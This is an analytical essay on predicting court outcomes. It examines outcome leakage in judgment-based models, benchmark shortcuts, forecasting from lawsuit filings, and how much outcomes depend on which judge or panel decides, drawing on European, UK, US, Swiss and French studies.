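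The legal section's low score is weak evidence against leakage. The section contains the Court's own reasoning, but it was missing from 360 of the 584 cases, so the model often had no legal text to use. Aletras and colleagues explain that the section is missing when the Court declares a complaint inadmissible, which counts as no violation. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 292 of the cases were non-violations.

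In 2020 a team at the University of Groningen published a larger study of the same Court, covering nine articles of the Convention. They left out the legal section because sentences like the one in *Palau-Martinez* reveal the result. Their average accuracy was 75%, again on balanced data. They then trained models only on cases up to 2013 (or up to 2005, in one test) and tested them on cases from 2014 onwards. For the three articles that Aletras and colleagues had used, average accuracy fell from 77% with a random split to between 58% and 68%, and it was lower when the gap between training and testing was longer.

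A time split leaves fewer cases to train on, so the Groningen team also ran the random split with a smaller training set. This hardly changed the accuracy, which suggests that the passage of time caused most of the fall in accuracy under the time split. The result with the ten-year gap is harder to interpret because the training set shrank much further. Some of the fall reflects a real difficulty for forecasters, since new kinds of dispute arise and the law changes. A random split hides this difficulty by training the model on cases decided later than some of the cases it is tested on.

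The same team tested a model that used only the surnames of the judges on the panel. It predicted 65% of outcomes correctly on average, about ten percentage points less than the models that used the text. This is limited evidence that outcomes depend on who decides, because surnames carry other information. The panel always includes the judge from the state accused of the violation, so the names indicate the country, and some countries violate certain rights much more often than others. The names also give a rough date, because judges serve for limited periods. The date could help the model because the team split these cases at random, so training and test cases could come from the same period. The model also had no data on how each judge voted. For example, Lech Garlicki, the Polish judge, sat on panels that found no violation of Article 13 in 38 cases and a violation in 6, but he may have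 disagreed with some of those decisions.

### Taking the judgment away

The most direct test of leakage is in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), where Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues compared the facts section of the final judgment with the "communicated case" for the same cases. The communicated case is a document that the Court sends to the accused government, often years before it rules. It summarises the applicant's complaint and lists the Court's questions, such as whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman treatment. The team trained a support vector machine and two versions of BERT on each description to predict whether the Court would find at least one violation, always testing on a later year.

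| Year of judgment | Always guessing "violation" | Best model, facts from the judgment | Best model, documents from before judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

In 2018 and 2019, the best models were about 19 and 25 percentage points less accurate when forecasting, but they still beat the base rate by eight or nine points. In 2020, even the best forecast was slightly less accurate than always guessing "violation". The training data contained equal numbers of violations and non-violations, which probably made the models predict violations too rarely.

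Retrospective classification collapsed in 2020, when all three models missed more than half of the violations. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in vocabulary, length and the mix of countries, but found nothing that would explain the drop. The results for 2016 and 2017 resemble those for 2018 and 2019, so 2020 may be a fluke. Even so, a model can score 92% one year and do worse the next than always guessing the same outcome.

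The fall from 92% to 67% can't all be attributed to leakage, because the communicated case gives only the applicant's version of events. By the time of the judgment, the Court has heard from the government and looked into the dispute, so its account contains relevant information that the earlier document lacks. A lawyer who had both sides' submissions would know much of this before the ruling. Switching from judgments to communicated cases therefore removes both the clues that the Court added because it knew the outcome and the government's side of the argument.

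Medvedeva and colleagues checked whether judgments gave better predictions only because they contained more text. They trimmed the judgment facts to the length of the communicated cases, and the support vector machine did about as well as before. They took this as a sign that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. But the check rules out only length, because the shortened text could still include the government's side.

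Other details suggest more specifically that wording matters. The hundred most influential features averaged about two and a half words for judgments but were mostly single words for communicated cases. The BERT models, which are better at picking up patterns across a sentence, usually did much better than the simpler model on judgments but no better at forecasting. This would be expected if stock phrases in judgments help the models identify the outcome, though a more capable model could also benefit from a fuller account of the dispute. Nobody has separated the two effects for this Court, which would require the government's submissions.

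### Two hundred phrases

In most courts, researchers can't get earlier documents. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried to measure leakage within the judgments. They used 13,253 judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. These contained 33,158 claims, since one judgment often decides several, such as one for unfair dismissal and another for unpaid wages. Each claim was labeled a win (40%), a loss (49%) or other (12%), which includes procedural orders.

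The models' input was only a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts about 80 words long. Language models had written both from the full judgment and were told to leave the outcome out of the summary. Even so, human annotators found signs of the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 claims in the test set. All but one of the trained models did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it couldn't recognise a phrase like "judgment for claimant".

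Watson and colleagues' best simple model used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. They then asked the language model DeepSeek which of these phrases might reveal the result, and it flagged 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They ran their own model with and without the flagged phrases.

| What the model could use | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 62.3 |
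| Everything in training, but not the 200 phrases in testing | 60.9 |
| Everything except the 200 phrases, in both | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |

Always guessing "loss" would score a macro-F1 of about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the full dataset. The 200 phrases alone therefore provide about 85% of the full model's improvement over that guess. But removing them lowers the score by less than one point, and with 1,128 claims a difference that small may be chance.

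These two results are compatible because the phrases overlap with the rest of the text. For example, a summary of a failed claim might contain the words "claimant failed to" and also mention that the claim arrived four months late. Either detail is enough to guess "loss", so a model can manage without the other. The phrases alone are enough for most of the score, but the rest of the text predicts outcomes nearly as well. We can't tell from the experiment how much the original model relied on each. It made some use of the phrases, because its score dropped slightly when they were removed from the test cases but not the training cases.

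Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use judgments if they check them carefully for leakage. How well this conclusion holds depends on whether the 200 phrases were the right ones. A law professor and a doctoral student independently judged whether each of 30 phrases leaked the outcome, and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Because of how the team drew the sample, DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30, so a reviewer who called every phrase a leak would also have matched it 67% of the time. These agreement rates are therefore very weak evidence that DeepSeek could tell which phrases leaked the outcome.

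Errors in the list affect both conclusions. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. A lawyer would know the type of claim from the start, so some of the 56.1 probably comes from legitimate information. Conversely, any leaking phrases that DeepSeek missed stayed in the text and contributed to the 61.6. The two human reviewers disagreed on about a quarter of the phrases, so a perfect list may not exist.

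Masking phrases also doesn't change which facts the writer chose to include. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports a test on the cleaned-up version of its dataset, in which a model predicted wins and losses using only the way the facts were framed. The test measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen win higher than a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 0.5. On findings that judges wrote after a trial, the model reached 0.72 and 0.66 in the two reported comparisons. On complaints that plaintiffs wrote at the start of a case, it reached 0.57 and 0.54. The cases differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that judges who know the result write the facts differently, even when no outcome words remain.

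Watson and colleagues also gave the same summaries to two doctoral students who specialised in employment law. They scored about 51, less than the model that saw only the 200 phrases. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (2023), Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon likewise found that people can't classify verdicts accurately from descriptions of the facts alone. The models that beat the students may use patterns in judicial writing that people overlook, or they may have benefited from training on 32,030 labelled claims. Under either explanation, their higher scores aren't evidence of better legal reasoning.

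The study didn't report training on earlier judgments and testing on later ones, though it kept all claims from one judgment together in either the training or the test set. Its figures therefore measure how well models classify past claims. Accuracy could be quite different for forecasts made from the forms that workers and employers file before a hearing.

### Benchmarks with the label printed inside

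A cruder version of the problem affects benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Court registries label each decision with details such as the type of court or the form of the document, and researchers can easily turn these labels into test questions. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) audited tasks of this kind using decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The audit started with a keyword scan that used no AI model. The scan looked for the name of each possible answer in the first 1,500 characters and, if it found none, guessed the most common answer.

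On a Dutch task that asks whether a document is a court's judgment or an advisory opinion, the scan got 96% right against a base rate of 50%. On a French task about the type of court, it got 84% against a base rate of 33%, because a decision of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, opens with the words "Cour de cassation". Some leaks came from how the data was collected. Every Lithuanian document included a website header that listed its category.

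Ovcharov next replaced the label names with a blank marker and put the same questions to nine language models. On the Dutch task, the accuracy of Qwen3 32B fell from nearly 100% to 52%. Across six tasks and nine models, accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, staying within one point of its original score on five of the six tasks. So a model may not need the answer even when the text contains it. But having the answer in the text hides differences between models. On the Dutch task, the best and worst models were less than one point apart before the masking and 48 points apart afterwards.

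Only one of these tasks involves predicting who wins. It uses French decisions with the ruling removed and asks for one of seven outcomes. Here the keyword scan found no label names and scored 32%, the same as always guessing the most common outcome. The language models scored between 30% and 44%. This test is especially hard because the models were given only the facts, while about 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reconsider the facts. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that little predictive ability remains once the answer is removed.

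Ovcharov also tested for memorisation by comparing the models' accuracy on decisions from 2023 or earlier with their accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models were less accurate on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3 points. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick had finished training before 2025 and couldn't have seen the recent decisions, but their accuracy fell by about as much as that of the others. As Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies, this similarity makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

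### Forecasting lawsuits from their filings

Large-scale forecasting is possible where courts keep the parties' documents. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 lawsuits in state and federal courts across 12 US states. After each filing, their model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Including settlements matters because many disputes end that way, and a dataset of judgments leaves them out.

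They closed most of the routes described above. The model's input excluded the document that recorded the outcome and anything filed on or after that document's date. The model compared a lawsuit only with similar ones that had ended before that lawsuit began. They trained the model on the 80% of cases that started earliest and tested it on the latest 20%.

The model's most probable outcome was correct for 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome in the test set. A simpler version that used only basic facts, such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, was correct for 58%. Adding the text of the filings, the comparison with similar cases and the records of the judges and law firms raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Information about judges and law firms contributed the least, although the outcomes of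 similar cases may already reflect their influence.

The average includes a small group of very predictable lawsuits. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only about one filing in twenty received such a confident forecast.

Some minor leaks may remain. The researchers split the cases by starting date, so a slow case in the training set could have ended after the first forecasts in the test set. They also used a language model to extract information from the filings, and its training data might have included the outcome of a famous case, though few of these lawsuits are likely to be famous. Other choices affect the score but aren't leaks. Long cases count for more because each filing gets its own forecast. The inputs also include earlier rulings in the same case, such as a decision to let part of a claim proceed. Litigants would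 know about these rulings, so a forecast should use them, but the model is then partly predicting a court from its own earlier decisions.

These results can be compared with the earlier ones by calculating what share of the base rate's errors each model avoids. Always guessing "settlement" is wrong for 55% of filings, while Lera and colleagues' model is wrong for 39%, so the model avoids about 29% of the errors. The same calculation gives 26% for Stiglitz's predictions of individual votes, and just over 20% for the best forecasts of the European Court in 2018 and 2019. With facts from the finished judgment, the best models for those two years avoided 68% and 81%. The courts and tasks are too different for a precise ranking, but the shares for the forecasts are much closer to each other than to those for retrospective classification.

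More information might improve the forecasts, but probably more for some filings than others. Lera and colleagues sorted the filings into fifteen groups by how uncertain the full model was, then compared it with the simpler version on the filings where the two disagreed. In the most certain group, the full model was right in 90% of the disagreements and the simpler one in 2%. In the least certain group, the simpler model was right slightly more often. Either the law doesn't settle those cases or the deciding information never reaches the court file, and we can't tell from the data which.

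## How much does an outcome depend on who decides?

The outcomes of some lawsuits that models can't predict may depend on which judge hears them. If a court assigns cases at random, researchers can measure the judge's effect without a prediction model. Over hundreds of cases, each judge gets roughly the same mix of strong and weak ones, so a large gap between two judges' averages must come mostly from the judges. The Groningen team's experiment with judges' surnames couldn't isolate the judges' effect in this way, because the surnames also revealed the accused country and the rough date.

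*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes a 1932 study by criminologists in New Jersey, where the court assigned defendants to judges at random. The most severe trial judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. The study also described an earlier experiment in which over a hundred mathematics teachers gave the same exam marks ranging from 28 to 92.

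The gap between two judges' averages is also the smallest share of cases on which they could disagree. If both New Jersey judges had sentenced the same 1,000 defendants, one would have imprisoned 577 and the other 336, so they would have disagreed about at least 241. The true number could be much higher, because the averages don't show how many defendants both judges would have imprisoned. If there were none, the judges would have disagreed about 913.

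Luck also produces gaps between judges' grant rates. If 30 identical judges each decided 100 cases and granted half of them on average, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 20 percentage points apart.

### When assignment isn't random

The method fails if some judges get different kinds of cases. Chyn and colleagues give the examples of judges who specialise and judges who work only certain days or hours. A bail judge who always works Saturday nights will see more bar fights than one who works Tuesday mornings. Researchers can check whether recorded features, such as the charge or the defendant's criminal history, are similar across judges, but they can't check unrecorded ones.

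Even automated systems for assigning judges have exceptions. The Swiss court that hears asylum appeals uses a program nicknamed the "Bandlimat" to pick three judges for each case, partly based on the language of the case. Language is related to the applicant's country of origin, so Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, adjusted for country before comparing judges. They also found that 2.5% of the judge assignments in their data had changed after the program made them. In case someone had moved a case to get a particular result, they counted these cases, where they could, under the judge the program originally picked. Counting them this way makes their estimate of the differences between judges, if anything, too low.

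### Asylum

Some of the largest gaps between judges are in US asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed immigration court decisions from January 2000 to August 2004. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Courts assigned most cases automatically, but administrators could move some by hand to even out workloads, and returning cases usually went to their original judge.

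The asylum officers who decide many claims before they reach a court also varied in how often they granted asylum. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. One officer granted none of 273 Chinese claims. At the office's average rate of 15%, about 41 of those claims would have succeeded.

More recent gaps are just as wide. TRAC, a nonprofit research centre that publishes records on individual judges, covered the six years to August 2025 in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures are less reliable evidence than the Miami comparison because they combine all nationalities. Specialised dockets, such as those with only detained applicants, may also account for some of the spread.

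They also combine years with very different denial rates. TRAC's *Judge Jason Hermus* (2026) reports that a judge who joined the Dallas court in March 2026 denied 97.4% of claims, compared with 70.1% for the whole court since late 2020. But judges nationwide were denying 94% of claims by June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), so the new judge may be close to the current norm.

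Part of the rise in denials comes from replacing judges. Only 43% of those who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026 had served before President Trump took office. In *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court*, Cottrell (2025) reported that 11 of the 12 San Francisco judges fired in 2025 had granted relief in more than 90% of cases. But denials also rose among judges who stayed. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. We can't tell from these figures how much of that came from changes in the judges' views, in policy or in the cases, but a model trained on these judges' older decisions would now overestimate most applicants' chances.

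The choice of judge probably matters in fewer cases now because almost everyone loses. If two judges each granted 5.5% of the same claims, the national rate in June 2026, they could disagree on at most 11% of them.

### Federal sentencing

Federal judges in the US once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Congress introduced in the 1980s partly to make judges more consistent. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) then tracked judges in 30 cities, comparing the sentences they gave with the minimums the guidelines recommended. This comparison partly adjusts for the seriousness of each judge's cases.

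By the Commission's measure, the average spread between judges in the same city grew from 18.2 just after *Booker* to 27.6 in the period ending in 2017. The spread can grow just because a city has more judges, but the standard deviation also rose, from 5.8 to 8.3, so judges seem to have used their new freedom in different ways.

TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges and about 301,000 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the highest and lowest median prison sentences among judges differed by at least 16 months. In seven courthouses there was no gap. In Philadelphia, the medians of 23 judges ranged from zero to 64 months. A median of zero means that at least half of a judge's defendants got no prison time. This may reflect an unusual caseload, since TRAC notes that semi-retired judges sometimes take on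 specialised work.

### The other judges on the panel

When judges sit together, each judge's vote also depends on who the others are. The US courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three, and within a given court and year, judges are assigned to panels almost at random. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, 2026) used a language model to label about 440,000 published decisions since 1892 as liberal or conservative. The labels matched those of human coders about 80% of the time, and the main findings remained after corrections for labelling errors.

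A vote counted as aligned if a Democratic president's appointee voted for the liberal side or a Republican president's appointee for the conservative side. On panels with three appointees of the same party, 56.6% of votes were aligned. The share was 2.3 percentage points lower for a judge with one colleague from the other party, and 4.8 points lower for a judge with two. These estimates compare each judge with the same judge on other panels, so they don't just reflect differences between moderate and partisan judges.

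Judges rarely dissent, even when the panel rules against their party's usual side. Judges with two colleagues from the other party dissented in only about 5% of such cases. A judge who doesn't dissent may agree with the ruling, have changed position during discussion, or think a dissent isn't worth the effort. A judge's vote on a panel therefore doesn't reliably show how they would have decided alone.

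The panel's makeup also affects who wins. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec reproduce an estimate by Alma Cohen that panels of three Democratic appointees favour the weaker party, such as an individual suing a corporation, 7.1 percentage points more often than panels of three Republican appointees.

The average rate at which panels side with the weaker party can hide most of the disagreement between them. Suppose one panel favours workers over employers and the government over immigrants, and another does the reverse. They could side with the weaker party equally often and still disagree on every case. In *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, Copus and Hübert (2025) used machine learning to find disagreements that standard methods hide. They estimate that the choice of panel alone could change the outcome in at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering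 the western US.

Hangartner and colleagues' estimate for Swiss asylum appeals is much lower, at least 8.4%. But it measures something narrower, the chance that a second panel drawn at random would decide the case differently. Swiss judges also reject most appeals, which leaves less room to disagree. The Swiss court doesn't publish individual votes, so the researchers inferred each judge's leaning from the decisions of the many panels the judge sat on. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would grant about 5% of appeals if they decided alone, and judges from the left-wing Social Democratic Party about 20%. In the best-fitting model, the chair decides alone in 45% of cases and the majority decides in the rest.

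### Level, pattern and occasion

Judges can differ in several ways, and a model would need different information to predict each. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of variation. A level difference means one judge is harsher than another across all cases. A pattern difference means judges weigh the features of cases differently, so they may rank the same cases in a different order. Occasion noise means the same judge would decide the same case differently at another time.

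In this invented example, two judges each sentence the same two defendants twice, with no memory of the first hearing. The sentences are in months.

| Judge and case | First hearing | Second hearing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, drugs | 35 | 31 | 33 |
| Judge A, fraud | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Judge B, drugs | 17 | 21 | 19 |
| Judge B, fraud | 25 | 21 | 23 |

Judge A's sentences average 27 months and Judge B's average 21. Each is 3 months from the overall average of 24, so the variance due to level is 3², or 9.

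Judge A is harsher overall but more lenient on fraud. The drugs case gets 26 months on average. If Judge A were simply 3 months harsher on everything, Judge A would average 29 months for it, but Judge A actually averages 33. The other three averages also differ by 4 months from what the level difference alone would produce, so the variance due to pattern is 4², or 16.

Finally, every sentence is 2 months from that judge's own average for the case, so the variance from occasion noise is 4. The three parts add up to 29, the average squared distance between a sentence and the mean for its case. Pattern accounts for 55% of the total, level for 31% and occasion noise for 14%.

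Chyn and colleagues' model of bail decisions offers one explanation of why judges differ in level and pattern. A judge detains a defendant if the estimated risk of misconduct is above a threshold. The threshold is b/(a + b + c), where a is how bad the judge thinks it is to release someone who then offends, b is how bad it is to detain someone harmless, and c is how good it is to detain someone who would have offended. If a and b are both 1 and c is zero, the threshold is 50%. If b rises to 3, the threshold rises to 75%. Judges who estimate risks identically but have different thresholds differ only in level. Pattern differences arise when judges estimate the risks differently, because they notice different things or because some estimate risk more accurately.

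There is good evidence that real judges differ in which cases they treat harshly, as well as in how strict they are overall. Henrik Sigstad studied more than 2,900 cases from Norway, Brazil and the US in which several judges voted on the same defendant. In up to half of the cases where they disagreed, a judge who was usually more lenient wanted the harsher result, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026). The share would be 50% if the judges' disagreements had nothing to do with their general strictness. Economists who use judges' leniency to study the effects of prison had worried that such reversals would bias their results, but both Sigstad and *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on these methods, conclude that the bias is small in practice. The reversals matter more for predicting a particular judge's decisions, since a model that learned only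 how strict the judge is would get these cases wrong.

*Refugee Roulette* describes a regional asylum office where only 3 of 42 officers had grant rates for Chinese applicants more than 50% above or below the office's average. For Indian applicants, 15 of 39 officers did, and their rates ranged from 3% to 88%. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because the average for Chinese applicants was 72%, and a rate 50% above that would exceed 100%. Even so, the officers seem to have disagreed much more about Indian applicants than about Chinese applicants.

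### Why occasion noise is hard to see

In the invented example, we could measure occasion noise because each judge sentenced each defendant twice. Real judges usually decide a case once, and from a single set of decisions we can't tell how much of the apparent pattern is chance. In the example, the true pattern variance is 16, but the same calculation would give 36 using only the first hearings and 4 using only the second.

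Comparing similar cases doesn't solve this. Hangartner and colleagues describe two men from Guinea who appealed to the Swiss court in autumn 2007. Both said they had fled political persecution, and neither had identity papers. The same three judges rejected one appeal and, less than six weeks later, allowed the other. A different judge chaired the panel the second time, which may explain why the outcome changed. But the judges may also have changed their minds, or one man may have been more convincing in a way that isn't in the record.

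Giving many judges the same file removes the differences between cases. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) used a Polish exam in which 232 judicial candidates sentenced the same defendant. They had six and a half hours to work from a file of over 100 pages, and good reason to take the exam seriously because the results affected their careers. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% actual prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would choose the same type of punishment only about 39% of the time. But each candidate sentenced the defendant only once, so even this study can't separate lasting differences between people from occasion noise, the variation in one person's decisions from one occasion to another.

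### Parole and meal breaks

The best-known claim about occasion noise is that hungry judges are harsher. It comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy option of refusing. Legal commentators still repeat the claim, and Horan, an Irish solicitor, mentions missed lunches in *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments*.

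The same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. These prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. Success rates would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never got tired or hungry.

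This can't be the whole explanation, since moving from prisoners with lawyers to those without would lower the rate only from 35% to 15%. Danziger and colleagues also reported that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would fill the last slots with quick refusals. Simulations suggested that this could produce part of the drop. Hunger or fatigue may still have played some role, but the study can't show how large it was because the cases weren't heard in random order.

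### The noise ceiling

Occasion noise limits how accurate any model of a judge can be. Suppose a judge would decide each case one way with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the other way otherwise. The best possible prediction is always the more likely decision, which is right with probability p, a limit called the noise ceiling.

We can't observe p directly, but we could estimate it by having the judge decide the same cases twice. The two decisions match if both are the usual one, with probability p², or both are the unusual one, with probability (1 − p)². The probability of a match is therefore:

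m = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2m − 1)) / 2

If a judge repeats 82% of decisions, 2m − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and p is 0.9. No model could then predict this judge's decisions with more than 90% accuracy in the long run. For a judge who repeats 70% of decisions, the limit is about 82%.

The formula assumes that every case is equally uncertain. Suppose instead that the judge is completely consistent in 64% of cases and flips a coin in the other 36%. Half of the coin flips would come out the same way a second time, so the judge would still repeat 82% of decisions. But the best model would get half of the coin flips wrong, which makes the ceiling 82%. For a judge who repeats 82% of decisions, the ceiling is therefore between 82% and 90%, depending on how the uncertainty is spread across cases.

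The calculation also assumes that the two decisions are independent. A judge who remembers the first decision may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the ceiling look too high. A model could also exceed the ceiling if its inputs included the causes of the variation, such as how tired the judge was. Developers can test raters by showing them the same pair of answers twice, but courts have little reason to give a judge the same case twice.

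We can also learn about the ceiling on accuracy from successful forecasters, because nobody can stay above it for long. Kirill Muzyka predicted 98% of the Supreme Court justices' votes in the 2024 term. Even allowing for some luck, the justices can't have been deciding many cases on a whim, at least by the time Muzyka made the final predictions.

Disagreement among judges limits a pooled model's accuracy, because the model makes the same prediction whoever is deciding. For the Polish exam, it could be right about the type of punishment at most 54% of the time, by always predicting a suspended sentence. In a more extreme example, the two San Francisco judges with the highest and lowest grant rates would disagree on at least 92% of cases if they had the same mix. In each of those cases, a pooled model could be right about only one of them. Its average accuracy across the two judges couldn't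 exceed 54%, even with complete information about every case, while a model given only the judge's name would be right 96% of the time.

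## Does a model trained on one judge predict that judge better?

A model trained on one judge isn't limited by disagreement among judges, as a model trained on many judges is, but it has far fewer cases to learn from. Suppose only 20 of a judge's 300 custody cases involve a parent with an addiction. The judge-specific model has to learn how the judge treats addiction from those 20 cases, while a pooled model may have hundreds. The judge-specific model will therefore do better only if the judge differs from colleagues by more than the error that comes from having so few cases.

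Two recent studies trained separate models for individual judges, and both concluded that judges follow distinctive patterns. That conclusion is probably right, but the studies' headline figures make the patterns look stronger than the data support.

### Thirteen French judges

Zambrano's French custody data contain 18,937 rulings. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted 31 facts from each judgment, such as what each parent had asked for, which parent the child preferred and whether each parent had a job. Zambrano then trained three standard kinds of model on these facts: random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost, a version of boosted decision trees. For each of the thirteen judges with more than 300 rulings, Zambrano trained a separate model on 80% of that judge's rulings. The pooled model was trained on 80% of the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges.

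The best judge-specific model had a macro-F1 of 92.85 (out of 100) and the best pooled model had 82.63, but they were tested on different cases. The judge-specific model was a support vector machine tested on 63 rulings by a judge with the pseudonym Orillon, and the pooled model was an XGBoost model tested on 2,376 rulings by other judges. The 92.85 is also the highest of 78 scores, because Zambrano ran three kinds of model for each of thirteen judges twice, with a slightly different mix of outcomes in the training data each time. In the second run, Orillon's support vector machine got 57 of the 63 rulings right instead of 60, and its score fell to 86.54. The pooled support vector machine scored 88.59 on the same 63 rulings.

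For the second run, Zambrano also reports how the pooled models did on each judge's test cases, so they can be compared with the judges' own models on the same cases. The table shows how many macro-F1 points each judge's own model gained over the pooled model of the same kind. A minus sign means the pooled model did better.

| Judge | Court and years | Test rulings | Random forest | XGBoost | Support vector machine |
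|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatole | Nancy, 2007–2015 | 165 | +2.4 | +4.7 | +9.2 |
| Babiche | Grenoble, 2008–2016 | 154 | +2.4 | +6.2 | +5.8 |
| Cabeche | Versailles, 2009–2017 | 147 | +9.9 | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Dacrons | Caen, 2011–2015 | 127 | +3.1 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Echevin | Caen and Lyon, 2007–2017 | 118 | +6.5 | +0.5 | +6.5 |
| Faubers | Besançon, 2008–2017 | 110 | +14.6 | −2.6 | +14.9 |
| Gargote | Lyon, 2011–2015 | 115 | +9.4 | +8.4 | +8.3 |
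| Hauynes | Bordeaux, 2011–2015 | 100 | +4.5 | −5.5 | −2.4 |
| Inconel | Caen, 2014–2017 | 82 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +7.1 |
| Jobelin | Chambéry, 2014–2017 | 82 | +1.1 | −4.8 | +17.2 |
| Kochias | Saint-Denis, 2008–2017 | 72 | +0.2 | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Labourg | Pau and Paris, 2008–2017 | 62 | +1.6 | +7.0 | +7.3 |
| Orillon | Lyon, 2008–2012 | 63 | +8.2 | +9.2 | −2.1 |
| **Average** | | | **+5.3** | **+3.1** | **+5.8** |

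(For Labourg's XGBoost model, Zambrano's comparison repeats the random forest's results, so the figure here uses the score from the study's main XGBoost results.)

With random forests, the judge's own model predicts better than the pooled model for all thirteen judges. With each of the other methods, it does so for nine of the thirteen. If each comparison were a coin flip, a 13–0 split in either direction would occur about once in 4,000 tries, and a split at least as lopsided as 9–4 about 27% of the time. The average lead is three to six points, well short of the ten-point gap between the headline figures. That lead is still notable because the pooled model trained on about 9,600 rulings, while the judges' own models trained on 246 to 659.

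Scores for single judges are very unstable. Hauynes's random forest scored 76 in the first run and 86 in the second, on the same 100 test rulings. Some models transferred very well to other judges, although Zambrano concludes that the patterns are not transferable from one judge to another. The highest score in the random forest comparison, 92.1, came from a model trained on Faubers, who sat in Besançon, and tested on Kochias, who sat on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean. Kochias's own model scored 84.7. The highest score with each of the other two methods also came from a model tested on another judge's rulings. Each comparison contains many more scores across judges than scores for a judge's own model, so the highest score may be due in large part to luck.

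### Siblings, courts and finished judgments

Each child in a family gets a separate ruling, so the thirteen judges' 6,962 rulings come from only 3,807 cases. Siblings share most of the recorded facts, including their parents' jobs, homes and histories, and they presumably often get the same outcome. If one child's ruling is in the training data and a sibling's is in the test set, the model can often predict the sibling's outcome by repeating the first child's.

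Zambrano doesn't mention keeping siblings' rulings together in the training or test set, and they seem to have been split up. Every judge's test set contains exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, rounded up. Splitting the rulings one by one would produce that, while keeping siblings together would often miss the target by a ruling or two. With a one-by-one split, if a child in the test set has one sibling, there is about an 80% chance that the sibling's ruling is in the training set.

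This leakage favours the judge-specific models. The pooled model's training data included no rulings by the thirteen judges, so it contained no siblings of the children in their test sets. The leakage would also make each judge-specific model do best on its own judge and worse on the others, which Zambrano takes as a sign of individual judging.

The pooled model's results suggest how large the effect could be. The model scored between 81 and 83, depending on the method, on held-out rulings from its own group of judges, but averaged between 77 and 79 on the thirteen judges' rulings. One judge's habits can't explain this gap, because the pooled group contains more than a thousand judges and the model didn't know which of them had made each ruling. The group's cases may be easier. But if split families explain the gap of three or four points, they could also explain most of the judge-specific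 models' average lead.

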